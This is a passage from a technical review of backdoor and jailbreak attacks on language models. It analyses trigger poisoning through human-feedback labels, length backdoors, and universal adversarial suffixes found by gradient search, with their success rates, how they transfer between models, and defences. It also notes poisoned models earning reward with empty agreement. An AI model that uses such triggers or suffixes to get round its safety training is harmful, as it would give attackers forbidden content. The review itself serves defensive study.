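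The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the unpoisoned model on 70.15% of test questions that began with "How" and on 54.37% of other questions. The second figure is hard to interpret by itself, because two models that tend to write answers of similar length would each give the longer one in up to about half of cases. Average lengths are more informative. The poisoned model's answers were about 16 tokens longer than the unpoisoned model's with the trigger and about 9 tokens longer without it, so more than half of the effect was also present in ordinary use.

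The attack was designed to leave safety intact, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger from 8.49% to 14.26%. With the trigger, the share rose only from 1.87% to 2.61%. The backdoor was therefore less precise and easier to notice than an attacker would want.

Wang and colleagues argue that their attack is more realistic than Rando and Tramèr's, because annotators typically rank answers without writing the prompts, and a common word attracts less attention than "SUDO". Their point about conspicuous triggers is reasonable, but their attacker picks the best comparisons from the entire preference dataset, which an ordinary annotator never sees, a limitation they acknowledge. Developers also differ in whether their annotators write prompts.

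### Reach over inputs and range of outputs

A trigger's reach is the set of inputs on which it works. Its range is the variety of outputs it can produce, which depends on how much of the output the attacker fixed in advance. A trigger can have wide reach and almost no range. In Kurita and colleagues' sentiment classifier, for example, the output $M(x+t)$ is "positive" for almost every review $x$ when the trigger $t$ is added.

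For most fixed-effect backdoors, a grader who knows the intended effect can tell from the output whether the trigger worked. The grader can look for "positive", for a complaint about the iPhone or for the words "hot coffee". With a jailbreak backdoor, the grader also has to read the request, because an answer to one forbidden question does not answer another. The compliance function $c(x,y)$ in the definition of the ASR therefore takes both the request and the answer.

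Some fixed effects do depend on the input. In one experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues planted a trigger that made the network classify each digit as the next one up, so checking whether the attack worked required knowing the original digit. But this rule covers only ten cases, and the attacker could train the network on examples of them all. A jailbreak attacker can't cover every case, because the poisoned data might contain a few hundred harmful answers and the model has to answer requests the attacker never thought of.

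Wang and colleagues' trigger fits this pattern less neatly, because it fixes only the length of the answer, and the model still writes a different answer to each question. They also tested a version of the attack without a trigger. When asked how to make a bomb, a model poisoned this way refused in 127 tokens, while the unpoisoned model refused in 46. Varied output is therefore not enough to make a backdoor a jailbreak. A jailbreak trigger must change whether the model provides the requested content, while leaving the model to work out what that content is.

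Reach and range can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| | The attacker fixes the effect in advance | The model answers each request on its own terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow reach** | "Iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" (Wallace and colleagues) | A jailbreak trigger that works mainly on one poisoned topic (Rando and Tramèr) |
| **Broad reach** | Rare words that force a label (Kurita and colleagues); a phrase that spoils output on unseen tasks (Wan and colleagues) | A universal jailbreak backdoor |

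A jailbreak trigger may well have a fixed effect inside the model too, which is to switch it from refusing to complying. If so, the attacker does not have to teach the model any answers, because it already has the knowledge from pre-training, and a universal jailbreak backdoor might be no harder to learn than a sentiment trigger. In Gu and colleagues' picture of two networks, the network that detects the trigger would only have to disable the refusal and let the other network answer.

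But the switch is useful to an attacker only if the model then gives a real answer. The most heavily poisoned models that Rando and Tramèr trained sometimes only agreed to a request without answering it. A trigger that produces the same "Sure thing!" for different requests has as fixed an effect as one that forces a label.

### How far the contrast with earlier work holds

Only one of Rando and Tramèr's two descriptions of earlier backdoors fits the evidence. They are right that Wan and colleagues' attack "only targets specific model behaviors". A favourable label and a string of gibberish are both effects the attacker chose beforehand, and neither gives anyone access to what the model knows. The universal jailbreak backdoor does have a wider range of effects than the text attacks described above.

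They also write that earlier backdoors planted through SFT were "specific to certain prompts or concepts", and cite Wan and colleagues as the example. This is too broad. The main purpose of that experiment was to reach unseen inputs. The researchers put the trigger, usually the name of a person or product, into ordinary test inputs from many fields, and the effect appeared in tasks that they had neither poisoned nor trained on. The attack does concern one concept in the sense that its trigger is usually a name, and it needs an input in which such a name can appear.

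Wan and colleagues' evidence of how widely their backdoor works is in some respects stronger than Rando and Tramèr's. Wan and colleagues tested on 119 tasks from categories missing from the training data and reported the damage by category. Rando and Tramèr took their test prompts from the same collection of conversations as the poisoned ones and reported average rewards.

Rando and Tramèr claim that RLHF can make a backdoor work on arbitrary unseen prompts and that SFT cannot. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT alone, with 5% or 10% of the data poisoned, and found no universal jailbreak backdoor. This test covered only one kind of effect, one dataset and one poisoning method. Wan and colleagues had already used SFT to plant triggers that worked on unseen tasks, so the result cannot be a general rule about SFT.

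Rando and Tramèr call Wan and colleagues' attack efficient because it needs only about 100 poisoned examples, whereas their own needs about 5% of the preference data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the experiment that used 100, Wan and colleagues trained on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, so the poisoning rate was about 2%. The jailbreak attack therefore needed about 20 times as many poisoned examples but only two and a half times the poisoning rate. The two attacks also differ in model, training method and effect, so neither ratio shows how much harder it is to plant a trigger with a wide range of outputs.

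## Adversarial suffixes: strings found by search after training

Attackers plant the backdoors described so far by changing the training data or the weights. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and search for a string that already has the desired effect. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) did this for classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2, an early text generator, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They called their strings triggers, the same word used for backdoors, although these strings were not planted in the model.

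One of the classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the sentence does follow. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another string made GPT-2 write racist text even when the user's words were harmless. The researchers found this string using a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and it also worked on a version about three times as large.

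These strings worked on many inputs, but each produced only one label, one answer or one kind of text. The 2019 paper explains why working on many inputs matters to an attacker: one person with access to a model can search for a string, and anyone can then use it without the same skill or access. The same is true of a planted trigger.

The single words also matched known biases in the dataset. The classifiers had learned to link certain words with certain labels, regardless of the rest of the pair. These links came from ordinary data, whereas a backdoor attacker creates them on purpose. Searches of this kind still succeed on newer systems. In *FlipJev* (2026), universal suffixes changed a model's decision on 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

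### Aiming at the start of an answer

A jailbreak needs a different target, because the attacker wants the model to write something the attacker does not have. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, aimed only at the first words of the answer. They looked for a suffix $s$ that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing:

$$\min_{s}\;-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p\big(a_j\mid x_j+s\big)$$

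Here $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are forbidden requests, $a_j$ is an opening that agrees to $x_j$ and restates it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns that opening. With $m=1$, the search fits the suffix to one request. A larger $m$ gives a universal suffix.

This objective assumes that a model that has started to agree will usually continue. The attacker chooses only the first few words and the model generates the rest, so many outputs remain possible. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make a cheerful opening more likely by changing the subject, for example to a request for a joke.

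An adversarial suffix can make a model start by agreeing and still fail to produce a harmful answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) recorded failed attacks in which the model agreed and then refused in the next sentence.

Zou and colleagues' search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing the input would change the probability of the opening. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights. Most of the later studies below also use GCG.

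### One suffix for many requests

A single adversarial suffix can work on many requests, although people often say that only a backdoor trigger can. Zou and colleagues reported such universal suffixes four months before Rando and Tramèr's paper. Rando and Tramèr correctly write that their trigger works "without the need to search for an adversarial prompt", but a universal suffix needs only one search.

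Suffixes fitted separately to each of 100 harmful requests worked for 99% of the requests on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open chat models. A single suffix per model, fitted to 25 requests together, worked on 98% of 100 held-out requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. These results come from separate experiments, but they give no sign that a suffix gets weaker when fitted to many requests. The requests came from AdvBench, which has many near-repeats, so the held-out test is better evidence that a suffix works on new requests than that it works on new topics.

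Zou and colleagues also tested their suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They fitted two suffixes to two sizes of Vicuna and a third to those models and two versions of Guanaco, another open model. The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests.

| Target model | No suffix | Best of the three suffixes | At least one of four strings works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
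| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the figures in the last column. There, a request counts as answered if any of the three suffixes works, or if a fourth string made by joining them does. For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. These figures are fair measures of what a persistent attacker could get, but they don't show how well a single universal string works. The middle column is closer to that, though the best suffix for each model was still chosen after the results were known.

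Zou and colleagues suggest that the rates on GPT-3.5 were high partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. The two models may therefore share weaknesses that Claude 2 lacks.

### Transfer between models is unreliable

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested how well suffixes transfer on 13 open models. "Universal" in the title means across models, not across requests. They repeated Zou and colleagues' set-ups with a less repetitive set of requests, ran each search three times and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. They reported how much adding a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers.

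The results depended heavily on how developers had trained the target model. Six of the models had been safety-trained with RLHF or DPO, and suffixes from Zou and colleagues' set-ups produced no average increase on three of these (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β). Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Searching directly on the larger version gave an average increase of only 4 percentage points.

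Models that had learned to refuse through SFT alone were much easier to attack. They refused most harmful requests when asked plainly, but searches for suffixes succeeded faster and more often on them. Most of the suffixes found also worked on new requests from five safety benchmarks.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They do not dispute the earlier numbers, but they reject the claim that GCG reliably produces strings that work on models in general. They also say that suffixes that jailbreak preference-trained models may exist, even if GCG seldom finds them.

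Preference training seems to make suffixes hard to find, but it is also where Rando and Tramèr's attack plants its trigger. An attacker who can't find a suffix for a model trained this way might still be able to use a planted trigger. This is a guess, because neither study tried both attacks on the same model.

### Why some suffixes reach further than others

Universality is a matter of degree, and even a suffix fitted to one request often works on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 such suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. In a smaller test, the average success rate was 35% for a Qwen2.5 model, 11% for Gemma 2 and 2% for a Llama 3.1 model. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on a defence, reports that suffixes fitted to one request worked on others in 51.3% of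 attempts.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the suffixes' effect to a few tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. Blocking the suffix's influence on these tokens made almost all previously successful attacks fail. Failed attacks usually succeeded after the researchers copied in the internal signals at these tokens from a successful attack.

A successful suffix contributes at least one and a half times as much to these tokens as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request contributes very little. The researchers call this hijacking, and it was stronger in suffixes that worked on more requests (rank correlation 0.55, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). Suffixes deliberately made to hijack more strongly also worked on more requests on average, which is evidence that hijacking helps cause universality. But a correlation of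 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and most of the analysis covers a single small model.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied how the suffix affects the model's tendency to refuse. They used the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier researchers had found that removing this direction suppresses refusals and adding it causes them.

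Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models (100 for each of 100 harmful requests) and tried them on the other requests. A suffix was more likely to work on a new request if it pushed the activations strongly against the refusal direction, and also if the request activated that direction only weakly without the suffix. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but succeeded on others.

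On every model, similarity between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success, while differences between individual requests and suffixes accounted for most of it. The subject of the original request therefore seems to be a poor guide to where a suffix will work, unlike the poisoned topic in Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack.

A search can also fit a suffix too closely to the requests or models used in it. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes that had not met their own objective worked on other requests in 71.3% of cases, compared with 46.3% for those that had. The paper's explanation is that heavily optimised suffixes depend on the exact words of one request. Zou and colleagues saw a similar effect when moving suffixes between models. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall.

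### Newer models and defences

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and on two much smaller models. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.9% | 63.4% |
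| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. A comparison of three models can't establish this, because the models differ in training as well as size, and GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers. They also kept the searches small to save computing power, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more often. If the grader had only checked for refusal phrases, the first figure in the table would have been 93.3%.

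Attackers usually can't search the largest commercial models directly with gradients, because the weights are secret. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) states that no method limited to querying a model produces universal jailbreaks that work on large frontier models. It therefore describes transfer from open models as the main danger. If so, Meade and colleagues' finding that transfer often fails is good news for developers, though the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier.

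Knowing how suffixes work also helps defenders. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the tokens just before the answer. This cut the success rate of a set of attacks from about 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two ordinary benchmarks fell by about 2 points or less. In *AnchorRep*, a different defence cut the success rate of suffixes on new requests from 51.3% to 1.8%.

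Ben-Tov and colleagues took their test suffixes from searches on undefended models, so their figures do not measure what an attacker could achieve by searching against a defended one. They also did not test a backdoored model. A planted trigger might not dominate the final tokens as a suffix does, and then this defence would do little against it.

### A universal suffix and a planted trigger compared

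An adversarial suffix exploits a weakness the model already has, while a backdoor trigger exploits one that an attacker planted. A poisoned model can have both kinds of weakness. In the 2024 contest on hidden triggers, one entry was a suffix that outperformed the planted trigger.

An attacker using GCG to find a suffix needs the weights of the target model or of one similar enough for the suffix to transfer. Planting a trigger doesn't require weights, but the attacker must get data into the training set. Anyone who has the suffix or trigger can then use it just by typing it in a prompt.

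The effort these attacks take is hard to compare because a suffix attacker needs computing time and a backdoor attacker needs influence over training data. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each search. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, fitting a suffix to ten requests takes as much computation as ten separate searches. Rando and Tramèr's attacker does no searching but has to corrupt about 5% of the preference data. A suffix attacker can also test each suffix on the model and discard failures, which are common. Two of the three suffixes that Meade and colleagues fitted jointly to both Llama 2 models got no harmful answers from either. Someone who poisons a dataset can't check the result until the developer has trained the model, and may not get another chance.

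In principle, a backdoor trigger should work more predictably on a new request than an adversarial suffix, because training can teach a model to respond to the trigger in any prompt, whereas the attacker learns how widely a suffix works only after finding it. The evidence for this is thin, because Zou and colleagues report the share of held-out requests on which one suffix worked, while Rando and Tramèr report only average rewards.

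Suffixes found by search often look like nonsense, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) says that simple checks can easily detect such strings. However, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes strings that fool classifiers and look natural to people. Someone planting a trigger can avoid detection more easily because they choose the string. All seven strings that Rando and Tramèr tried, including one that was a single token long, corrupted their reward models, so an attacker could probably choose a string that no check for odd text would flag.

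A filter that reads the request or the answer should work about equally well against both attacks, since each leaves the forbidden request in plain words. Zou and colleagues suspected that such a filter in Claude's chat interface had blocked some of their attempts. They doubted that these filters would keep working for long, because attackers had defeated comparable detectors for images.

Changes to the model are a bigger problem for someone relying on a suffix. Zou and colleagues showed their results to the affected companies before publication and expected the printed examples to stop working. *Snare* (2026) compared a model with a version that had a small set of added weights, and reports that suffixes found on one hardly ever worked on the other. The researchers had trained those weights as a defence, so an ordinary update might break fewer suffixes. An attacker who has the new weights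 can search for another suffix.

A planted trigger can survive some further training, as the rare-word triggers in BERT and the pre-training backdoor of Souly, Rando and colleagues did. Training a new model from scratch on clean data removes the trigger, and the attacker has to poison the data again. But if the developer reuses the poisoned data, the trigger may reappear in the new model without further work by the attacker.

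## The 2023 experiment: a trigger planted through human feedback

Rando and Tramèr, who presented their experiment at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, assumed that the attacker is one of the people a developer pays to supply feedback for RLHF. This person writes prompts and, for each one, chooses between two answers that the model wrote, but can't write the answers or edit the model's weights.

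### What the annotator does

An honest annotator tries to get harmful answers from the model but marks the less harmful one as better. The attacker adds the trigger to the end of some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. In Rando and Tramèr's setup, the attacker wants the finished model to comply with harmful prompts when the trigger is present and to stay safe otherwise, so that nobody notices the backdoor.

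These false choices should reverse the reward model's judgement, but only on prompts with the trigger. Take a forbidden request $x$, a trigger $t$, and two answers, one safe and one harmful. A successfully poisoned reward model $r_\phi$ should satisfy both of these inequalities:

$$r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{harm}})<r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{safe}})$$

$$r_\phi(x+t,\,y_{\text{harm}})>r_\phi(x+t,\,y_{\text{safe}})$$

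Both lines compare the same two answers, and only the prompt changes. The upper inequality describes an ordinary reward model, and the lower one describes the backdoor. If the upper inequality did not hold, RLHF would produce a model that is unsafe all the time, and the developer would find out quickly.

Users never interact with the reward model, so poisoning it successfully is not enough to jailbreak the language model. The backdoor must transfer to the language model during PPO, when the attacker no longer has any influence. For that to happen, the reward model's preference for harmful answers when the trigger is present must extend to new answers that nobody has labelled. The PPO prompts must also contain the trigger, so Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the annotators' prompts for PPO.

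Another difficulty for the attacker is that PPO can only reinforce answers that the language model produces. Suppose the model complies with 2% of triggered requests at the start of PPO (an invented figure). One pass through the data would then produce about four compliant answers if there were 212 triggered prompts, and about 43 if there were 2,127. Rando and Tramèr point out that a higher poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker both by strengthening the reward model's reversed preference and by giving PPO more compliant answers to reinforce.

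### A simulated attack on real data

Rando and Tramèr altered a public dataset from Anthropic because hiring annotators and collecting new comparisons would have cost too much. Annotators had judged harmlessness in one part of the dataset and helpfulness in another. The harmlessness part contains 42,537 comparisons, according to *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which describes later attacks using the same part. In most of their experiments, Rando and Tramèr picked comparisons from this part at random, added the trigger to the prompts and swapped the labels on the answers.

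They also simulated two attackers who choose what to poison. The "oracle" attacker poisons the comparisons in which one answer is much more harmful than the other, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data. The "narrow" attacker poisons only conversations about one harmful topic, murder.

The language models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model family from Meta. Rando and Tramèr trained each with SFT on the preferred answers from both parts of the dataset, then used only the harmlessness part for the reward model and PPO. The SFT data included the poisoned examples, so the language models had already been trained on the trigger followed by harmful answers before RLHF began. They say in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but they give no figures for that version.

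### The reward model is easy to corrupt

Rando and Tramèr measured a reward model's accuracy as how often it gave the higher score to the answer the original annotator had preferred. They ran about 2,200 test comparisons twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger added to every prompt. Low accuracy with the trigger means the attack worked.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, random | 7B, oracle | 7B, narrow | 13B, random |
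|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | – | – | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 26.9% | – | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy hardly moved. The poisoned 7B reward models scored between 73.3% and 74.8% on clean prompts, compared with 73.1% for the unpoisoned one, and the 13B models scored between 75.0% and 77.0%. A developer who checked accuracy in the usual way would see nothing wrong. (Rando and Tramèr's introduction gives a fall "from 75% to 44%" at the lowest rate, which matches the average of the two sizes. One line of the paper prints that rate as 0.05%, but 212 of 42,537 is 0.5%.)

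With 212 poisoned comparisons, the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs is 42.5%, so it prefers the more harmful answer in 57.5% of them, which is a weak preference. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the trigger had removed the preference for safe answers without reversing it. The unpoisoned model's accuracy is only 73.3%, so reversing all of its choices would give 26.7%. The fall to 42.5% is about two-thirds of the way to that complete reversal. When 5% of the data is poisoned, the reversal is nearly complete, which explains why more poison adds so little after that.

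The size of the score difference matters as well as its direction, because PPO trains on the scores. Rando and Tramèr plotted the reward model's score margin between the safe and harmful answers with the trigger against the same margin without it. For an unpoisoned reward model, the two margins rise together. As the poisoning rate increases, the relationship turns negative, and the harmful answer gets its largest lead with the trigger on the pairs where the safe answer had its largest lead without it. This helps an attacker because the trigger gives the most clearly harmful answers the largest reward advantage.

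Rando and Tramèr describe the three ways of choosing examples as about equally effective, which is fair at poisoning rates of 4% and above. At 0.5%, random choice did best. At 3%, it did worst on the 7B model, with 38.2% against 29.0% and 30.2% for the other two. Sampling error on 2,200 comparisons is about 2 points either way, so these gaps are too large to come from the choice of test prompts, but they could come from differences between training runs.

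All seven trigger strings lowered the accuracy of 7B reward models similarly. For the finished language model, however, Rando and Tramèr report results for triggers other than their main one only at a poisoning rate of 3%, at which even the main trigger failed under standard training. The claim that any trigger works is therefore untested for the complete attack.

### The language model is harder

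Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned reward models to train language models, which they tested on 224 held-out prompts, with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers. The researchers set no numerical threshold for success, so the outcomes below are their own descriptions of how far the scores fell.

| Language model | Poisoned data | Outcome with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
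| 7B and 13B | Random, up to 4% | No clear backdoor |
| 7B and 13B | Random, 5% | Backdoor appears |
| 7B and 13B | Random, 10% | Stronger backdoor |
| 7B, two passes of PPO | Random, 3% | Backdoor, but weaker than at 5% |
| 7B | One topic, 3% | High success on that topic, little spread to others |
| 7B, SFT alone | Random, 5% and 10% | No universal backdoor |

It took 212 poisoned comparisons to corrupt the reward model, but about ten times as many for the corruption to carry over to the language model. Between those two amounts, a developer could have a badly corrupted reward model and a finished chat model that still refuses harmful requests.

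The average score on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same as poisoning increased. Rando and Tramèr also checked whether training for harmlessness alone had made the models too reluctant to answer, which might have hidden a backdoor. They repeated the attack at 3% poisoning while training for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the backdoor spread no better.

They conclude that model size does not affect robustness, since the attack began to work on both sizes at 5% poisoning. However, to save money they used 7B reward models even for the 13B language models. The test therefore varied only the size of the language model, and using the same size of reward model could explain why the threshold did not change. Comparing two sizes less than a factor of two apart would also be weak evidence about the effect of size. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning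 in LLM Post-Training*, found that a 1.7B model resisted a combined attack on SFT and the reward model, while 4B and 8B models did not.

The 5% threshold looks approximate. The 7B reward models poisoned at 4% and 5% are almost equally corrupt, with accuracies of 30.4% and 28.2%, yet only the one poisoned at 5% produced a backdoor. The extra 426 triggered prompts may have made the difference. Reinforcement learning also varies from run to run, and Rando and Tramèr report no repeated runs at either rate, so the threshold for this set-up might be somewhat lower or higher.

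Two passes of PPO at a 3% poisoning rate use a triggered prompt 2,552 times, more than the 2,127 times in one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts seen. But the two runs also used different reward models, and the one poisoned at 3% had learned the reversal much less completely (38.2% against 28.2%). One would expect weaker rewards to produce a weaker backdoor. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the reward model fixed and changing only the prompts.

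### Did the trigger reach new topics?

Rando and Tramèr write that a successful trigger works on "prompts and topics not seen during training". The evidence for new prompts is good, since the 224 test prompts were held out. The evidence for new topics is much weaker, because in the successful runs they chose the poisoned conversations at random. A random sample of 2,127 conversations will cover nearly every common subject in the dataset, which also supplied the test prompts.

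Only the narrow attack kept most topics free of poison, and its trigger worked well on murder but spread little to other kinds of harm. However, the narrow attack poisoned 3% of the data and the universal one 5%, so the smaller amount of poison may also have limited the spread. A better test would poison 5% of the data, leave out several topics completely and then try the trigger on those. Rando and Tramèr report no such test. Their trigger may well work on topics that were never poisoned, but they have shown only that it works across many topics when the poisoned data also covers many topics.

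The narrow attack's results also weakly suggest that the reversal spread across topics in the reward model but not in the language model trained on its scores. Rando and Tramèr say they tested all their reward models on the same prompts. If that includes the models poisoned only on murder, those models had learned to prefer harmful answers across the whole range of topics, with an accuracy of 30.2% at the poisoning rate used for the narrow attack.

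One explanation is that the trigger appeared only on prompts about murder during PPO too. The reward model would have given higher scores to harmful answers on triggered prompts about fraud or drugs, but PPO included no such prompts, so the language model was never rewarded for complying with one. If this is right, a universal trigger needs triggered prompts on many subjects during PPO, even though the reward model can learn the rule from a single subject. Wan and colleagues' earlier attack on instruction tuning offers some support for this, since their trigger did far more damage on new tasks when they spread a fixed number of poisoned examples over more training tasks.

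Rando and Tramèr instead attribute how widely the trigger works to PPO's ability to generalise, and they take the failure of SFT alone as confirmation.

A plausible mechanism supports their view. In SFT, the model learns to imitate one stored answer for each prompt. If that answer is only slightly worse than the one the annotator rejected, the model learns only slightly worse behaviour. A reward model learns from the difference between the two answers, and PPO then pushes the language model as far as it can in the direction of that difference, so its outputs can become more harmful than any answer in the data.

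But the comparison varied more than the training method. Unpoisoned models scored substantially higher for harmlessness after RLHF than after SFT alone. An SFT model therefore has less safe behaviour for a trigger to switch off, so the same trigger would produce a smaller gap. The SFT data also suited an attacker poorly, because they came from pairs of answers in which even the worse one may have been evasive. Later researchers, including Sanderson and colleagues, have used SFT alone to plant jailbreak triggers that work on held-out requests.

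### What the models wrote

An appendix to the paper shows how several models answered eight randomly chosen harmful test prompts, with and without the trigger. Eight prompts are too few to estimate a success rate, but they give examples of the answers that the scores summarize.

With 5% of the data poisoned, the 13B model complied with all eight triggered requests, in replies of one to 22 words. The 7B model wrote more but less to the point. It refused one request outright. Elsewhere it turned the request into a story or a question, gave a long list that mostly advised against the act, or repeated the same few words until it reached the length limit.

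When 10% of the feedback data was poisoned, the answers became less helpful. The 13B model responded to six of the eight triggered requests with only a cheerful agreement.

At 10%, the 7B model gave a row of dots in answer to all eight prompts without the trigger, and the 13B model did so for seven. The clean reward model evidently did not penalise this, since the average score on clean prompts did not drop. "Clean behaviour preserved" therefore means only that the model stayed harmless, even if its answers were useless.

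Poisoning doesn't explain all the useless answers, because the unpoisoned 7B model answered six of the eight plain requests by asking the user to repeat the question. That reply is never harmful and fits any prompt, and RLHF had trained the model to use it almost everywhere. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "a brittle process" and say that they adjusted the training and the reward model's data to reduce such failures. They suggest that repeated rounds of human feedback, in which people would mark useless answers down, might have prevented these failures.

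A reward gap in these models is therefore good evidence that the trigger shifts them from avoiding harmful requests to agreeing to them, but poor evidence that their answers are useful. How much the attacker gains depends on the model's capabilities, and Rando and Tramèr caution that 7B models know little about many of these subjects. A larger model with the same backdoor might give detailed answers, or it might learn that agreeing is enough to earn a high reward, as the 13B model apparently did at 10%. The experiment doesn't show which would happen.

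They released their code and a set of poisoned models for others to study. Rando later helped run the 2024 contest on hidden triggers.

### What the developer has to get wrong

The attack depends on several choices by the developer, and changing some of them would stop it cheaply.

The most important is that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers. If a second annotator ranked the answers to the attacker's prompts, the trigger would end up attached to honest labels, and the reward model would learn nothing unusual about it. Rando and Tramèr mention this option and note that Anthropic had not tried it because one annotator per prompt gave good results. Pathmanathan and colleagues regard universal backdoors as less practical for a related reason, since annotators must be able to put triggers into prompts. (Their own backdoor attacks add a trigger to the prompt as well, so the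 objection applies equally to those.)

The attack also depends on developers reusing the annotators' prompts in PPO. Otherwise, the language model might never be trained on a prompt containing the trigger at that stage. Anthropic reused these prompts, but OpenAI did not for InstructGPT.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks the labels. Counting unusual strings would expose their main trigger, which ends more than 2,000 prompts at the 5% poisoning rate. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a more ordinary phrase, but ordinary users might then set it off. Automatic filters that look for odd training examples seem to help less. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three general kinds, based on the examples' internal representations, gradients or training loss, on preference data with 5% of the pairs poisoned. None caught most of the randomly chosen poisoned pairs, although these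 tests used DPO, not PPO.

The attacker must also poison a lot of data, at rates Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical". That is surely right for one person among thousands of annotators, but some annotation teams are small. If a team of 40, about the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, divided the comparisons equally, each person would supply 2.5% of them and two people working together would reach 5%. They would have to falsify every comparison they made, and a supervisor checking their work might well notice.

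The use of old data could have biased the results in either direction. Other models had written the answers in Anthropic's dataset before the experiment began, so the simulated attacker could not test prompts on the model under attack and keep those that produced one clearly harmful answer. A real attacker could, and might need fewer examples. But a real attacker can choose only between the two answers the model gives. If the developer collects feedback in rounds and the model has already learned to refuse, both answers will often be refusals, and the attacker will have no harmful answer to prefer. Rando and Tramèr say only that the attack might behave differently when a developer collects data during training.

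Some newer training methods cannot be attacked this way. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct, uses no preference labels from outsiders. Such rules work better for mathematics and code than for refusals, which usually require judging what the user is asking and why.

### Why RLHF looks both general and robust

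Rando and Tramèr credit RLHF with spreading the trigger's effect to any prompt once the backdoor is implanted. They also call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack, referring to how much poisoned data is needed to implant the backdoor.

"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" attributes both the backdoor's generality and the difficulty of planting it to the attacker's indirect influence on the language model. The attacker supplies a preference that depends on the trigger, rather than answers for the model to copy. If the language model learns that preference, it can apply it to requests the attacker never thought of. But the attacker can neither write nor score the model's answers during PPO, so a small amount of poisoned data may affect only the reward model.

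They also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because annotators often disagree, so any method that works must tolerate many wrong labels. This argument is less convincing, because the reward model is the stage that learns from the noisy labels, and 0.5% poisoning corrupted it. Tolerance for random mistakes, which tend to cancel out across prompts, gives little protection against an attacker's false labels. Those labels all err in the same direction and share a trigger string, so the reward model can learn them as a rule.

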